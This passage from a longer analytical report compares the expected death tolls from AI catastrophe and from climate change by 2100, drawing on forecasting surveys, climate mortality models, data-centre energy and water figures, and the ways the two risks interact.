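Laying out the steps lets a critic dispute one of them without rejecting the whole argument, but the resulting estimate is still imprecise. Raising the probability of every step by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, gives about 13%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence that a step has a 40% chance rather than 50%, so someone using this method could justify almost any estimate between the tournament's two medians.

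We can't tell which estimate is right from the forecaster's job. Someone who works on AI may notice dangers that outsiders miss, but probably also has many colleagues who share the same fears, so ten such estimates from one office shouldn't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Why century-long forecasts are hard to trust

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions, mostly about politics and economics, that resolved within about two years. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts a century ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because its questions take so long to resolve.

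Humanity's survival to 2100 would barely favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance over one who gave it 3%. The first forecaster gave survival a 99.62% chance and the second gave it 97%, a ratio of 1.03.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given different examples to guide them. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still exceed the gap between the tournament's two groups.

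The participants had also seen seven earlier estimates in their reading material on AI, four of which were 5%. A forecaster with no strong view of their own might easily give a figure close to 5%.

Reciprocal scoring offers a partial test, because it identifies the participants who best understood what others thought. They were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median chance of a catastrophe was 3%, compared with 12%, and the chance of extinction was 0.24%, compared with 3%. But that group was only five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they predicted other superforecasters well, which may only mean that they knew one another.

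The choice of experts and the use of percentages probably made the forecasts too high, but the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which probably made their own forecasts too low. Nobody can estimate these errors well enough to calculate a corrected figure.

### The reply that a wide range is still information

Defenders of such forecasts accept most of these criticisms but reply that people who ignore the numbers still have to judge the risk. A government that does nothing about a danger acts as if the chance is low enough to ignore. People who state a probability and their reasons can at least be questioned about them.

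If the tournament's medians are anywhere near right, an AI catastrophe is neither nearly certain nor as unlikely as one in a million. The superforecasters put the chance at about 1 in 47, even though they had money at stake, were habitually sceptical and had no obvious professional interest in AI. Several sceptics in the follow-up study thought even a 1% risk was too high to accept.

This reply works better for catastrophe than for extinction. The tournament's medians for catastrophe differ by less than a factor of six, and those of the top reciprocal scorers are closer still, at 1.8% and 3%. For extinction, the medians differ by a factor of eight, and individual estimates differ by factors of thousands. The agreement on catastrophe is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the participants had read the same material and spent months discussing it together.

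The range is more useful for some decisions than for others. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 1%, both groups' medians justify it, and nobody has to decide which group is right. If it is worth taking only above 5%, the experts' median justifies it but the superforecasters' doesn't, so the decision depends on which group is right, and four months of argument between them did not settle that.

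## Which danger has the higher expected death toll?

AI has a much higher expected death toll by 2100 than climate change if the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament are right about the odds. If the superforecasters are right, the two tolls are close, and which is higher depends on how much the world warms and which climate deaths are counted.

### The basic calculation

The forecasters gave probabilities, so turning their answers into deaths takes some assumptions. Suppose 10 billion people are alive when disaster strikes, roughly the population that demographers expect in 2100. Extinction kills all of them, and any lesser catastrophe kills the minimum that counts as one, a tenth of humanity or 1 billion people. Then:

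E = x × 10 billion + (c − x) × 1 billion

Here x is the chance of extinction and c is the chance of catastrophe. The tournament's catastrophes included extinctions, so x must be subtracted from c to avoid counting extinctions twice. The AI totals in the table were calculated for this report from the tournament's medians; the forecasters did not publish them. The climate totals come from Bressler's mortality model and from Pearce and Parncutt's 1,000-ton rule.

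| Danger | Calculation or source | Expected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters' odds | 0.38% × 10 billion + 1.75% × 1 billion | about 55 million |
| AI, experts' odds | 3% × 10 billion + 9% × 1 billion | 390 million |
| Warming of 2.4°C | Bressler | 9 million |
| Warming of 4.1°C | Bressler | 83 million |
| Warming of 2°C | 1,000-ton rule | about 1 billion, over roughly a century |

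By the superforecasters' odds, AI's expected death toll is about six times that of 2.4°C of warming but only two-thirds that of 4.1°C. By the experts' odds, it is well above both. Climate change exceeds the experts' figure for AI only under the 1,000-ton rule. That row deserves little weight because its billion deaths are an assumption.

Interpolating linearly between Bressler's totals gives 26 million deaths at the 2.8°C of warming expected under current policies. The Climate Impact Lab estimates about 40 million for a moderate emissions path. Both figures are below the superforecasters' 55 million deaths from AI, though not by much.

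The emissions path matters as much as the choice of forecaster. *Climate Change Could Become Leading Global Risk Factor for Health* (Fletcher, 2021) reports that holding warming to 2.4°C instead of 4.1°C would save 74 million lives in Bressler's model. That is more than the expected death toll from AI based on the superforecasters' odds.

Most of the expected deaths from AI come from extinction, which accounts for 38 million of the superforecasters' 55 million and 300 million of the experts' 390 million. The superforecasters thought a lesser catastrophe was nearly five times as likely as extinction, but extinction counts for ten times as many deaths.

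### Break-even odds

Readers who trust neither group can ask how likely extinction from AI would have to be for its expected deaths to equal those from climate change. The answer is the climate total divided by the population:

x* = D / 10 billion

| Climate deaths (D) | Break-even chance of extinction from AI |
|---|---|
| 9 million (2.4°C) | 0.09% |
| 26 to 40 million (about 2.8°C) | 0.26 to 0.40% |
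| 83 million (4.1°C) | 0.83% |
| 1 billion (1,000-ton rule) | 10% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% almost equals the break-even chance for current policies, while the experts' 3% is far above it. These break-even chances leave out lesser AI catastrophes. If those are 4.6 times as likely as extinction, as the superforecasters thought, the break-even chances fall to about 0.06% and 0.57% for Bressler's two cases and 6.8% for the 1,000-ton rule.

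Some well-known researchers give odds of extinction high enough for AI's expected death toll to match even the largest climate figure. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. At the other extreme, James Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% implies 50,000 expected deaths from extinction, fewer than heat due to warming already kills every two months by the Lancet Countdown's estimate.

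### Adding hunger and a climate disaster

Bressler counts only deaths from temperature. The hunger projections discussed earlier add about 610,000 deaths a year by 2050. If the annual toll rises steadily from zero in 2020 to that level in 2050 and then stays there, the total is about 9 million deaths by 2050 and 40 million by 2100. Those projections mostly assume high emissions, so a range of 20 to 40 million by 2100 is more reasonable for current policies. The lower end is simply half the 2100 total, because nobody has published a matching projection for 2.8°C.

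These figures leave out deaths from a breakdown of food supply or political order. If warming had a 1% chance of causing a breakdown that killed 2 billion people, that would add 20 million expected deaths.

| Climate deaths included, current policies | Expected deaths by 2100 | Compared with AI at 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 26 to 40 million | Lower |
| Temperature and hunger | 46 to 80 million | About equal |
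| Temperature, hunger and a 1% chance of 2 billion deaths | 66 to 100 million | Higher |

The extra 1% chance of 2 billion deaths raises the Climate Impact Lab's figure from 40 million to 60 million, which can put climate change ahead of AI even without the hunger deaths. It makes little difference if AI's expected toll is based on the AI experts' odds. That chance would have to be roughly 16% for climate change to match the resulting 390 million.

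No study supports 1% in particular, but the tournament offers weak evidence for a similar figure. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median chance of a catastrophe from any cause as 9.05%. Subtracting their figures for nuclear war, AI, disease and natural disasters such as asteroids leaves about 1.1% for everything else, including climate change. This evidence is weak because medians from separate questions do not have to add up. The same subtraction for extinction leaves 0.53%, which is more than the superforecasters gave AI, and it is hard to believe that they thought the remaining dangers were more likely than AI to end humanity.

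The table also compares the two dangers unfairly. It adds a disaster of 2 billion deaths to the climate side but still counts every lesser AI catastrophe as the minimum, 1 billion deaths, even one that killed 9 billion of 10 billion people. If lesser AI catastrophes killed 3 billion people on average, the superforecasters' total would rise from 55 million to about 90 million, which is within the range for climate change again. The experts' total would rise to 570 million.

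On the superforecasters' odds, then, the calculation cannot separate the two dangers. Reasonable changes to either side reverse the order.

### Medians and means

The AI totals use each group's median forecast, but an expected value needs a mean. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1% and 30%, and each is equally likely to be right. The median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the third forecaster had said 2%. That median implies 100 million expected deaths. The mean is about 10.4%, which implies a little over 1 billion.

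The tournament's forecasts were spread out enough for this to matter a great deal. If we convert all participants' forecasts of extinction from AI into yearly risks and leave out the few who answered zero, three ways of averaging them give very different totals:

| Average | Yearly risk | Risk from 2023 to 2100 | Expected deaths from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.4% | 43 million |
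| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% | 100 million |
| Mean | 0.12% | up to 8.9% | up to 890 million |

The geometric mean averages by ratios, so the geometric mean of 0.01% and 1% is 0.1%. The last row is an upper limit because averaging the yearly risks before adding them up over the century gives too much weight to the highest forecasts.

The mean is the right choice only if every forecaster deserves equal trust. A handful of very high forecasts account for most of the mean, and some participants described careless answers in the tournament, such as giving an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. But discarding forecasts because they are high would assume they are wrong. The choice of average can change the AI total by a factor of up to 20, while the superforecasters' and experts' totals differ by a factor of seven.

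Climate estimates have the same problem on a smaller scale. For the moderate path, Carleton and colleagues' mean estimate of the increase in the death rate in 2100 is nearly three times their median. Bressler's totals use central estimates, so they may also be lower than the expected toll. Using means throughout would therefore raise the estimates for both climate change and AI, probably more for AI.

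### The same calculation with other forecasts

The tournament's forecasts date from 2022. The newest comparable odds come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the odds of the same kind of catastrophe under scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

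The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The published results include no forecast for extinction, so any estimate of expected deaths involves guessing what share of these catastrophes would kill everyone. If the share is a quarter, as in the experts' 2022 forecasts, the new odds give 65 million expected deaths with slow progress and 325 million with rapid progress. If none killed everyone and each killed 1 billion people, the totals would be 20 million and 100 million.

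A one in five chance of the rapid scenario, with every other future treated as slow, gives about 117 million expected deaths. That is slightly above the highest total for current policies in the table of climate deaths above. The new survey and the tournament had different panels, so the lower totals are not evidence that experts have become less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a much wider range. In this 2023 project, which paired sceptics with worried experts, the sceptics ended at a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and the worried experts at 20%. Existential catastrophe was defined as extinction or an extreme, lasting collapse, so it is reasonable to assume that nearly everyone would die.

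| Source of the odds | Expected deaths from AI |
|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 12 million |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, 2022 | 26 million |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, 2022 | 52 million |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 65 million |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 325 million |
| Worried experts, 2023 | 2 billion |

The best-scoring superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of their whole group's median. The totals for the two groups of top scorers differ by a factor of two, compared with a factor of seven for the full groups.

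Four of the six totals are below the 66 to 100 million for climate change under current policies, a range that includes hunger and the 1% disaster. The two higher totals come from people who assumed rapid progress or were already worried about AI, so the ranking depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI's early progress, which is a reason to give the slow scenario less weight than history alone would justify.

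Other recent forecasts, including those in the 2026 Delphi study, can't be used to estimate the expected death toll because they count financial losses alongside deaths. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert saw a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event killed exactly 50 people, the expected toll would be 31 deaths, so the AI disasters that forecasters consider most likely could add almost nothing to the total.

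### Ord's odds, and why 100 to 1 is not a ratio of deaths

The best-known published comparison of the two dangers is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI with the wrong goals and about 1 in 1,000 for climate change. These estimates are easier to compare than forecasts from different surveys because one person made both, using the same definition. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that Ord's figure for AI already assumes people will make a serious effort to reduce the danger.

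It would be a mistake to conclude that AI has 100 times the expected deaths, because people can survive an existential catastrophe, and Ord's odds leave out every disaster from which humanity recovers. The ratio of expected deaths is:

(a × f × N + A) / (b × g × N + B)

Here a and b are the chances of existential catastrophe from AI and from climate change, and N is the population. Such a catastrophe would kill, on average, a fraction f of the population if AI caused it and g if climate change did. A and B are the expected deaths from all less severe harms of AI and climate change, respectively. The ratio equals a / b only in special cases, such as when f equals g and A and B are both zero.

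For climate change, B is large. If existential catastrophes kill everyone, Ord's odds give 1 billion expected deaths from AI and 10 million from climate change, a ratio of 100 to 1. Adding 40 million ordinary deaths from temperature brings the climate total to 50 million and lowers the ratio to 20 to 1. Another 40 million deaths from hunger would lower it to about 11 to 1. If half of the AI catastrophes also left almost everyone alive, it would be under 6 to 1.

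Counting deaths from lesser AI disasters would raise the ratio again. Still, most of the expected deaths from climate change come from heat and hunger that do not threaten humanity's survival, and Ord's figure was not meant to include them.

### Other published comparisons

Seven forecasters from the group Samotsvety used a lower threshold, estimating the chance that each danger would directly kill more than 1 million people in at least one of the next ten years. They put it at about 10% for AI and 2.5% for climate change, compared with 23% for war and 22% for natural pandemics (Samotsvety, 2024).

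The forecasters disagreed far more about AI, with estimates from 1% to 40%, than about climate change, with estimates from 1% to 5%. The published figures combine the forecasts using the geometric mean of their odds, which limits the influence of high estimates. A plain average gives 17% for AI and 3% for climate change, which raises the ratio between them from about 4 to nearly 6.

One forecaster explained an estimate that works out at 40%. It gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if that happened, and a 20% chance if it did not:

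0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This forecaster counted wars fought with AI. Samotsvety also let one event count under several headings, so a biological weapon designed by AI and used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The 10% is therefore the chance of a disaster in which AI plays a large part, even if the disaster might have happened without AI.

The yearly threshold makes climate change look less deadly. A danger that killed 500,000 people every year for ten years would kill 5 million without reaching the threshold of a million in one year. The Lancet Countdown attributes about 500,000 heat deaths to warming in 2023. One of the forecasters also cited an outdated WHO projection of climate deaths. The probabilities also don't show how far above a million the toll might go, and the largest possible tolls account for most of the expected deaths from AI.

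Governments have also begun to assess the two dangers together. A 2022 American law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND's (2024) assessment for the Department of Homeland Security covered AI and rapid, severe climate change alongside nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets.

A window of about 30 years leaves out most deaths from warming, because they come late. Fletcher reports that in Bressler's hotter case, the yearly toll reaches 4.6 million only at the end of the century. But the shorter window also leaves out most of the AI risk that the superforecasters foresaw. By the same calculation as before, their odds for 2050 give 10 million expected deaths from AI, while the experts' odds give about 149 million. Bressler's curve gives roughly 3 million temperature deaths by then, and hunger adds as many as 9 million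 more. These totals are much smaller than those for 2100, but AI and climate change are again nearly tied on the superforecasters' odds, and AI is again far ahead on the experts'.

The median expert in the 2026 survey attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and all other dangers make up the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no separate figure for climate change.

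## Do climate change and AI make each other more dangerous?

Climate change and AI probably make each other somewhat more dangerous, but the links researchers can quantify are small. The electricity that all data centres used in 2025 may cause 20,000 to 50,000 deaths by 2100, and AI accounts for about a fifth of that. Warming could add more to the danger from AI if it led to war between major powers, but there is little evidence that it will.

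### Why the two tolls cannot simply be added

The previous section compared the two death tolls as if each danger would be just as large without the other. If AI adds to warming, or warming makes an AI disaster more likely, some deaths depend on both:

E = C + A + I

C is the expected deaths from climate change in a world without AI, and A is the expected deaths from AI in a world without warming. I is the additional deaths that happen only because both dangers exist. It is negative if one danger reduces the other, for example if AI helps people cut emissions.

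Suppose climate change alone would kill 40 million people (C), AI alone would kill 50 million (A), and the interaction between them would kill another 5 million (I), for a total of 95 million. Stopping warming would save 45 million lives, and stopping AI would save 55 million. Those two figures add up to 100 million because both include the 5 million deaths from the interaction.

Published estimates treat these shared deaths inconsistently. Participants in the 2022 tournament were forecasting the actual future, which includes warming, so their odds for AI should already include any effect of warming. Bressler took his emissions from a 2016 economic model, built before the boom in AI data centres.

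### Electricity and emissions

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Japan uses roughly that much today, according to the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*.

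Data centres also run email, banking and video streaming, so AI uses only part of their electricity. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's water institute, estimates that AI used 93 of the 448 TWh that data centres consumed in 2025, a little over 20%. It cites projections that this share will reach 40% by 2030. The report's total for all data centres in 2025 is 8% below the IEA's.

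News coverage often attributes the resource use of all data centres to AI. According to the headline of the UN's press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), AI's water use in 2030 will match the needs of 1.3 billion people. Harlan writes that AI data centres will by then use three times as much electricity as Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh combined. Both figures are for all data centres, so AI's share would be about 40% of each.

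To estimate the deaths from a year of this electricity, we can multiply it by the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour, then divide by the number of tonnes that cause one death:

485 billion kWh × 0.45 kg = 218 million tonnes

218 million ÷ 4,434 ≈ 49,000 deaths by 2100

The figure of 0.45 kg per kWh is slightly too high. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centres' 2024 emissions at about 180 million tonnes. They used about 415 TWh that year, which works out at 0.43 kg per kWh. Aczel and colleagues' figures imply 0.42 kg. At that rate, emissions come to 204 million tonnes and deaths to 46,000.

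The assumed warming matters much more. Bressler's rate of one death per 4,434 tonnes assumes 4.1°C of warming. At his rate for 2.4°C, one death per 9,318 tonnes, the result falls to 22,000 deaths. Interpolating linearly between the two rates gives about 28,000 deaths at the 2.8°C expected under current policies. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because Bressler's low and high estimates at 2.4°C range from 44,000 fewer deaths to 106,000 more.

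The IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035. If they rise steadily until then, emissions from 2025 to 2035 will total about 3 billion tonnes and cause roughly 400,000 deaths by 2100 at 2.8°C of warming. That is less than 1% of the 55 million deaths expected from AI on the superforecasters' odds, and AI would be responsible for only some of the data centres' emissions. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia think emissions could reach 500 million tonnes in 2035 if people adopt AI rapidly, but that would still be too little to affect the comparison.

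Bressler's rate leaves out air pollution, which kills people much sooner than climate change does. The Lancet Countdown attributes 2.78 million deaths a year to fossil-fuel pollution. Data centres account for about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, and if they caused the same share of these deaths, they would kill about 14,000 people a year. The true number is probably lower, since nearly half of data centres are in the United States, where power stations filter out much of their pollution. But demand from data centres can keep old plants open. Aczel and colleagues give the example of a coal plant in Clover, Virginia, whose owners have postponed its closure until 2045.

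AI could also raise emissions by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates this growth could increase the world's energy use in 2035 by 1 to 4%. If emissions rose in proportion, that would add roughly 350 to 1,400 million tonnes, at least as much as the data centres add. Higher incomes protect people from heat, but the IEA expects most of the extra growth to be in rich countries, and most of the people at risk live in poor ones.

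### Water

According to Aczel and colleagues, generating electricity for data centres took about 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025, including about 900 billion for AI. They expect the total to reach 9.3 trillion litres in 2030. The servers also need water for cooling.

Aczel and colleagues note that 4.5 trillion litres would meet the basic household needs of over 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, at 20 litres a day each. The comparison doesn't mean that 600 million people go without water. Water that evaporates from a Canadian reservoir would not otherwise have reached a village in Niger, where people lack mainly pipes and treatment. The 4.5 trillion litres is about 0.1% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide.

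Harm from water use is more plausible close to a data centre in a dry year. During a severe drought in 2021, Microsoft's site at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used 84 million litres of water, when earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million. Local farmers objected. UNRIC also mentions Uruguay, where a drought in 2023 left Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink, but the data centre there was still only planned. Neither case includes a death count.

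Cutting emissions can make water shortages worse. Aczel and colleagues calculate that replacing coal with bioenergy lowers the carbon footprint of electricity by 72% on average but increases its water footprint more than thirtyfold. A company that made this switch in a dry region could prevent heat deaths elsewhere while leaving its neighbours with less water.

### Emissions that AI could prevent

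The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI tools could prevent 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035, four times what data centres would emit in its main projection. The reduction would equal about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Some of these tools find methane leaks in satellite images. Others adjust heating and cooling in large buildings, which can save around 10% of the energy used.

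AI also helps grid operators predict how much power wind and sun will supply and how much people will use, so they can burn less gas as a precaution. Extending such programmes enough to increase the use of renewables by 1% would prevent 120 million tonnes of emissions by 2035, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*.

The table converts these emissions into deaths by 2100 at Bressler's rates. The 2.8°C column again assumes a straight line between his two cases.

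| Carbon dioxide, in tonnes | Basis | 2.4°C | 2.8°C | 4.1°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2025: 40 million | Estimate | 4,300 | 5,400 | 9,000 |
| All data centres in 2025: 204 million | Estimate | 22,000 | 28,000 | 46,000 |
| All data centres in 2035: 350 million | Projection | 38,000 | 47,000 | 79,000 |
| Prevented by AI in 2035: 1,400 million | Projection | 150,000 saved | 190,000 saved | 320,000 saved |

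The savings in the last row are possible, but nobody has measured savings on that scale. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure that people adopt these tools widely, so the effect in 2035 could be marginal. A year later, it found that a lack of digital skills held energy companies back the most. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that companies are building data centres much faster than they are adopting the tools. Some uses of AI would also raise emissions, for example if driverless cars drew passengers away from trains.

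The two sides of the table also involve different kinds of AI. A program that controls a building's heating is usually small and specialised, and does not need the very large models behind chatbots. Many of the savings would therefore remain available even if companies stopped building larger models.

The 1,400 million tonnes don't include cuts from new discoveries, such as a cheaper battery material. In 2023, Google DeepMind used AI to predict about 380,000 stable new crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of them and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. AI may still speed up this research, but so far no measured cut in emissions has come from it.

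### Flood and heat warnings

AI could also save lives without lowering emissions. Harlan mentions better disaster warnings, and AI systems that already help to protect the low-lying Maldives.

In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google showed that their AI system could predict extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system identified them on the day. They did not measure how many lives the extra time saved.

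Other studies show that forecasts and warnings can prevent deaths, though they did not test AI. Jeffrey Shrader and colleagues found that more Americans die when the weather turns out more extreme than forecast. They estimated that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year in the United States. Jeremy Hess and colleagues estimated that a heat plan in the Indian city of Ahmedabad, which combined warnings with training for health workers, prevented about 1,190 deaths a year.

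If the world warms by 2.8°C, AI's emissions in 2025 will cause about 5,400 deaths by 2100. Better warnings could plausibly save that many people worldwide every year, but only where people receive them and have somewhere safe to go.

### Climate change as a risk factor for AI

A risk factor is something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the idea from Toby Ord and give his example of a war between great powers. Such a war might kill few people compared with a catastrophe, but it could push governments to develop far more dangerous weapons. Ord measures a risk factor by the difference it makes:

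F = P(X | the factor as it is) − P(X | no factor)

Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6, so the possibility of such a war adds about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1% he gave climate change.

Warming could make AI more dangerous if drought, migration and energy shortages led to conflict. Governments that distrust each other are less likely to share warnings about dangerous AI systems or agree on limits, and more likely to skip safety tests to stay ahead.

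The evidence for this argument gets weaker at each step. The experts who attributed 3–20% of conflict risk to climate were assessing conflict within countries, mostly poor ones. Cooperation on AI depends largely on the United States and China, which have over 90% of the world's specialised AI computing capacity, according to Aczel and colleagues. A civil war in the Sahel would have little effect on relations between them.

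Most people displaced by a changing climate stay in their own countries. In 2021, the World Bank projected that up to 216 million people could move within their countries by 2050 because of climate change. People who cross borders can have a larger political effect. Elias Dinas and colleagues found that the far-right Golden Dawn party gained about two percentage points on Greek islands where many refugees landed in 2015. A nationalist government might be less willing to sign an AI treaty, but neither study covers that link.

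Energy shortages can bring governments together as well as divide them. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 in response to an oil embargo. In September 2026, during the Hormuz crisis, Harlan reported that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were expected to discuss AI safety, though probably not climate change. Expensive energy could also make AI safer for a while by slowing data centre construction.

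If warming accounted for a twentieth of the danger that Ord attributes to great-power war, it would add about 0.08 percentage points to existential risk. If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, that would mean 8 million expected deaths, almost as many as Bressler projects from temperature at 2.4°C. The figure of a twentieth is only an illustration, and only some of those deaths would involve AI. But even a weak link to a very large danger could cause more expected deaths than all the emissions from data centres.

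### AI as a risk factor for climate change

AI could also make it harder to limit warming. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that an AI arms race could discourage countries from cooperating on other problems and divert money from those problems. They present this as a hypothesis and deliberately leave most of AI's benefits out of their analysis, so their paper can't show whether AI does more harm than good.

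Competition over AI has already made companies' climate goals harder to meet. Google set out in 2020 to run entirely on carbon-free energy by 2030, and Microsoft promised that by the same year it would remove more carbon than it emits. Harlan reports that both companies' emissions are still rising.

The two dangers could also combine in a single disaster. The IEA warns that AI makes cyberattacks easier and more powerful, while energy systems become more vulnerable as they depend more on software. A cyberattack that caused a long blackout in Phoenix would kill far more people during the simulated heatwave described earlier than in mild weather. Warming increases the number of days on which such an attack would be deadly, and an attacker can use weather forecasts to choose one.

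## Is the number of expected deaths the right way to rank dangers?

Expected deaths are a sound first measure for ranking dangers, but they leave out things that many people reasonably care about. Counting future generations, or treating one huge disaster as worse than many small ones, raises AI in the ranking. Considering fairness to people who emitted little raises climate change. Uncertainty about the odds can shift the ranking either way.

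### The case for counting expected deaths

An expected death toll counts every death equally, whether it happens in Niger or Norway and whether it is caused by heat or an engineered virus. It also includes unlikely disasters, weighted by their probability.

Another argument for ranking dangers by expected deaths holds even for a disaster that can happen only once. Dividing a danger's expected deaths by the population gives the average person's chance of dying from it. In a world of 10 billion people, that chance is 0.55% for AI, with 55 million expected deaths on the superforecasters' odds, and 0.4% for temperature, with 40 million deaths. People who did not know whether they would be farmers in Pakistan or engineers in California would be less likely to die in the world with fewer expected deaths.

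A small probability can also seem less reassuring once it is multiplied by the death toll. Around 2000, physicists assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, could create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. One team put the chance below 2 in 100 million and called this a safe limit. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, this limit meant up to 120 expected deaths. Another team's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, meant up to 60,000. Kent stresses that these were upper limits and the real risk could have been far lower, but few people would accept a limit of 60,000 expected deaths as grounds for approving an experiment.

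It is debatable whether all deaths should count equally. If people who die from heat lose 10 years of life on average, and people killed in an AI catastrophe would lose 40, then 40 million temperature deaths amount to 400 million lost years of life and 55 million AI deaths to 2.2 billion. The ratio of AI's toll to that of temperature rises from less than 1.4 when counted in deaths to more than 5 when counted in years of life.

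Some safety rules also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones. Under Dutch guidelines for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, an accident that would kill ten times as many people has to be 100 times less likely. By that standard, a 1% chance of a billion deaths is 100 times as bad as the certain deaths of 10 million people, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

### When the worst cases set the average

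For some dangers, the average depends almost entirely on disasters that nobody has seen. Suppose the chance that a disaster kills more than x people follows a power law:

P(N > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

Here N is the death toll, m is the smallest toll the danger can cause, and a sets how quickly larger tolls become less likely. When a is 2, a toll ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. The average toll is m × a / (a − 1) if a is greater than 1. Otherwise, the average is infinite, because larger tolls become less likely too slowly to offset their size. In the table, m is 1 million deaths.

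| a | Chance of more than 1 billion deaths | Average with no upper limit | Average if at most 10 billion can die | Share of that average from tolls above 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 2 million | 2 million | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 6 million | 5 million | 14% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 250 | None | 28 million | 57% |

The average death toll is always finite, because a disaster can't kill more people than are alive. But the average is more than five times as high in the last row as in the row above it, and the record of past disasters is too short to distinguish between those two rows with any confidence.

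Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, built his famous "dismal theorem" on this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He measures welfare instead of deaths, and assumes that each further loss hurts people more as they approach destitution, without limit. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly, as they do under a power law. Weitzman shows that when researchers have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data, their uncertainty about it fattens the tail. The harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so in theory people should give up almost everything to avoid it.

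In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) illustrates the problem using climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fits a bell curve and a power law to the same two assumptions, an even chance that sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The chance that it exceeds 10°C is 7 in 10 million on the bell curve and 1.4% on the power law, about 20,000 times as high.

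Scientists have since narrowed the range, but the choice of curve still matters. If the chance of exceeding 5°C is 5%, as the IPCC's 2021 range suggests, the chance of exceeding 10°C is about 4 in a billion with the bell curve and about 0.2% with the power law. But that much warming would take centuries, so a count that stops at 2100 would miss most of the resulting deaths.

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who created the DICE model that Bressler used, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) explains that it requires both a fat tail and harm that grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. A society that treated harm this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit, which no real society would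 do.

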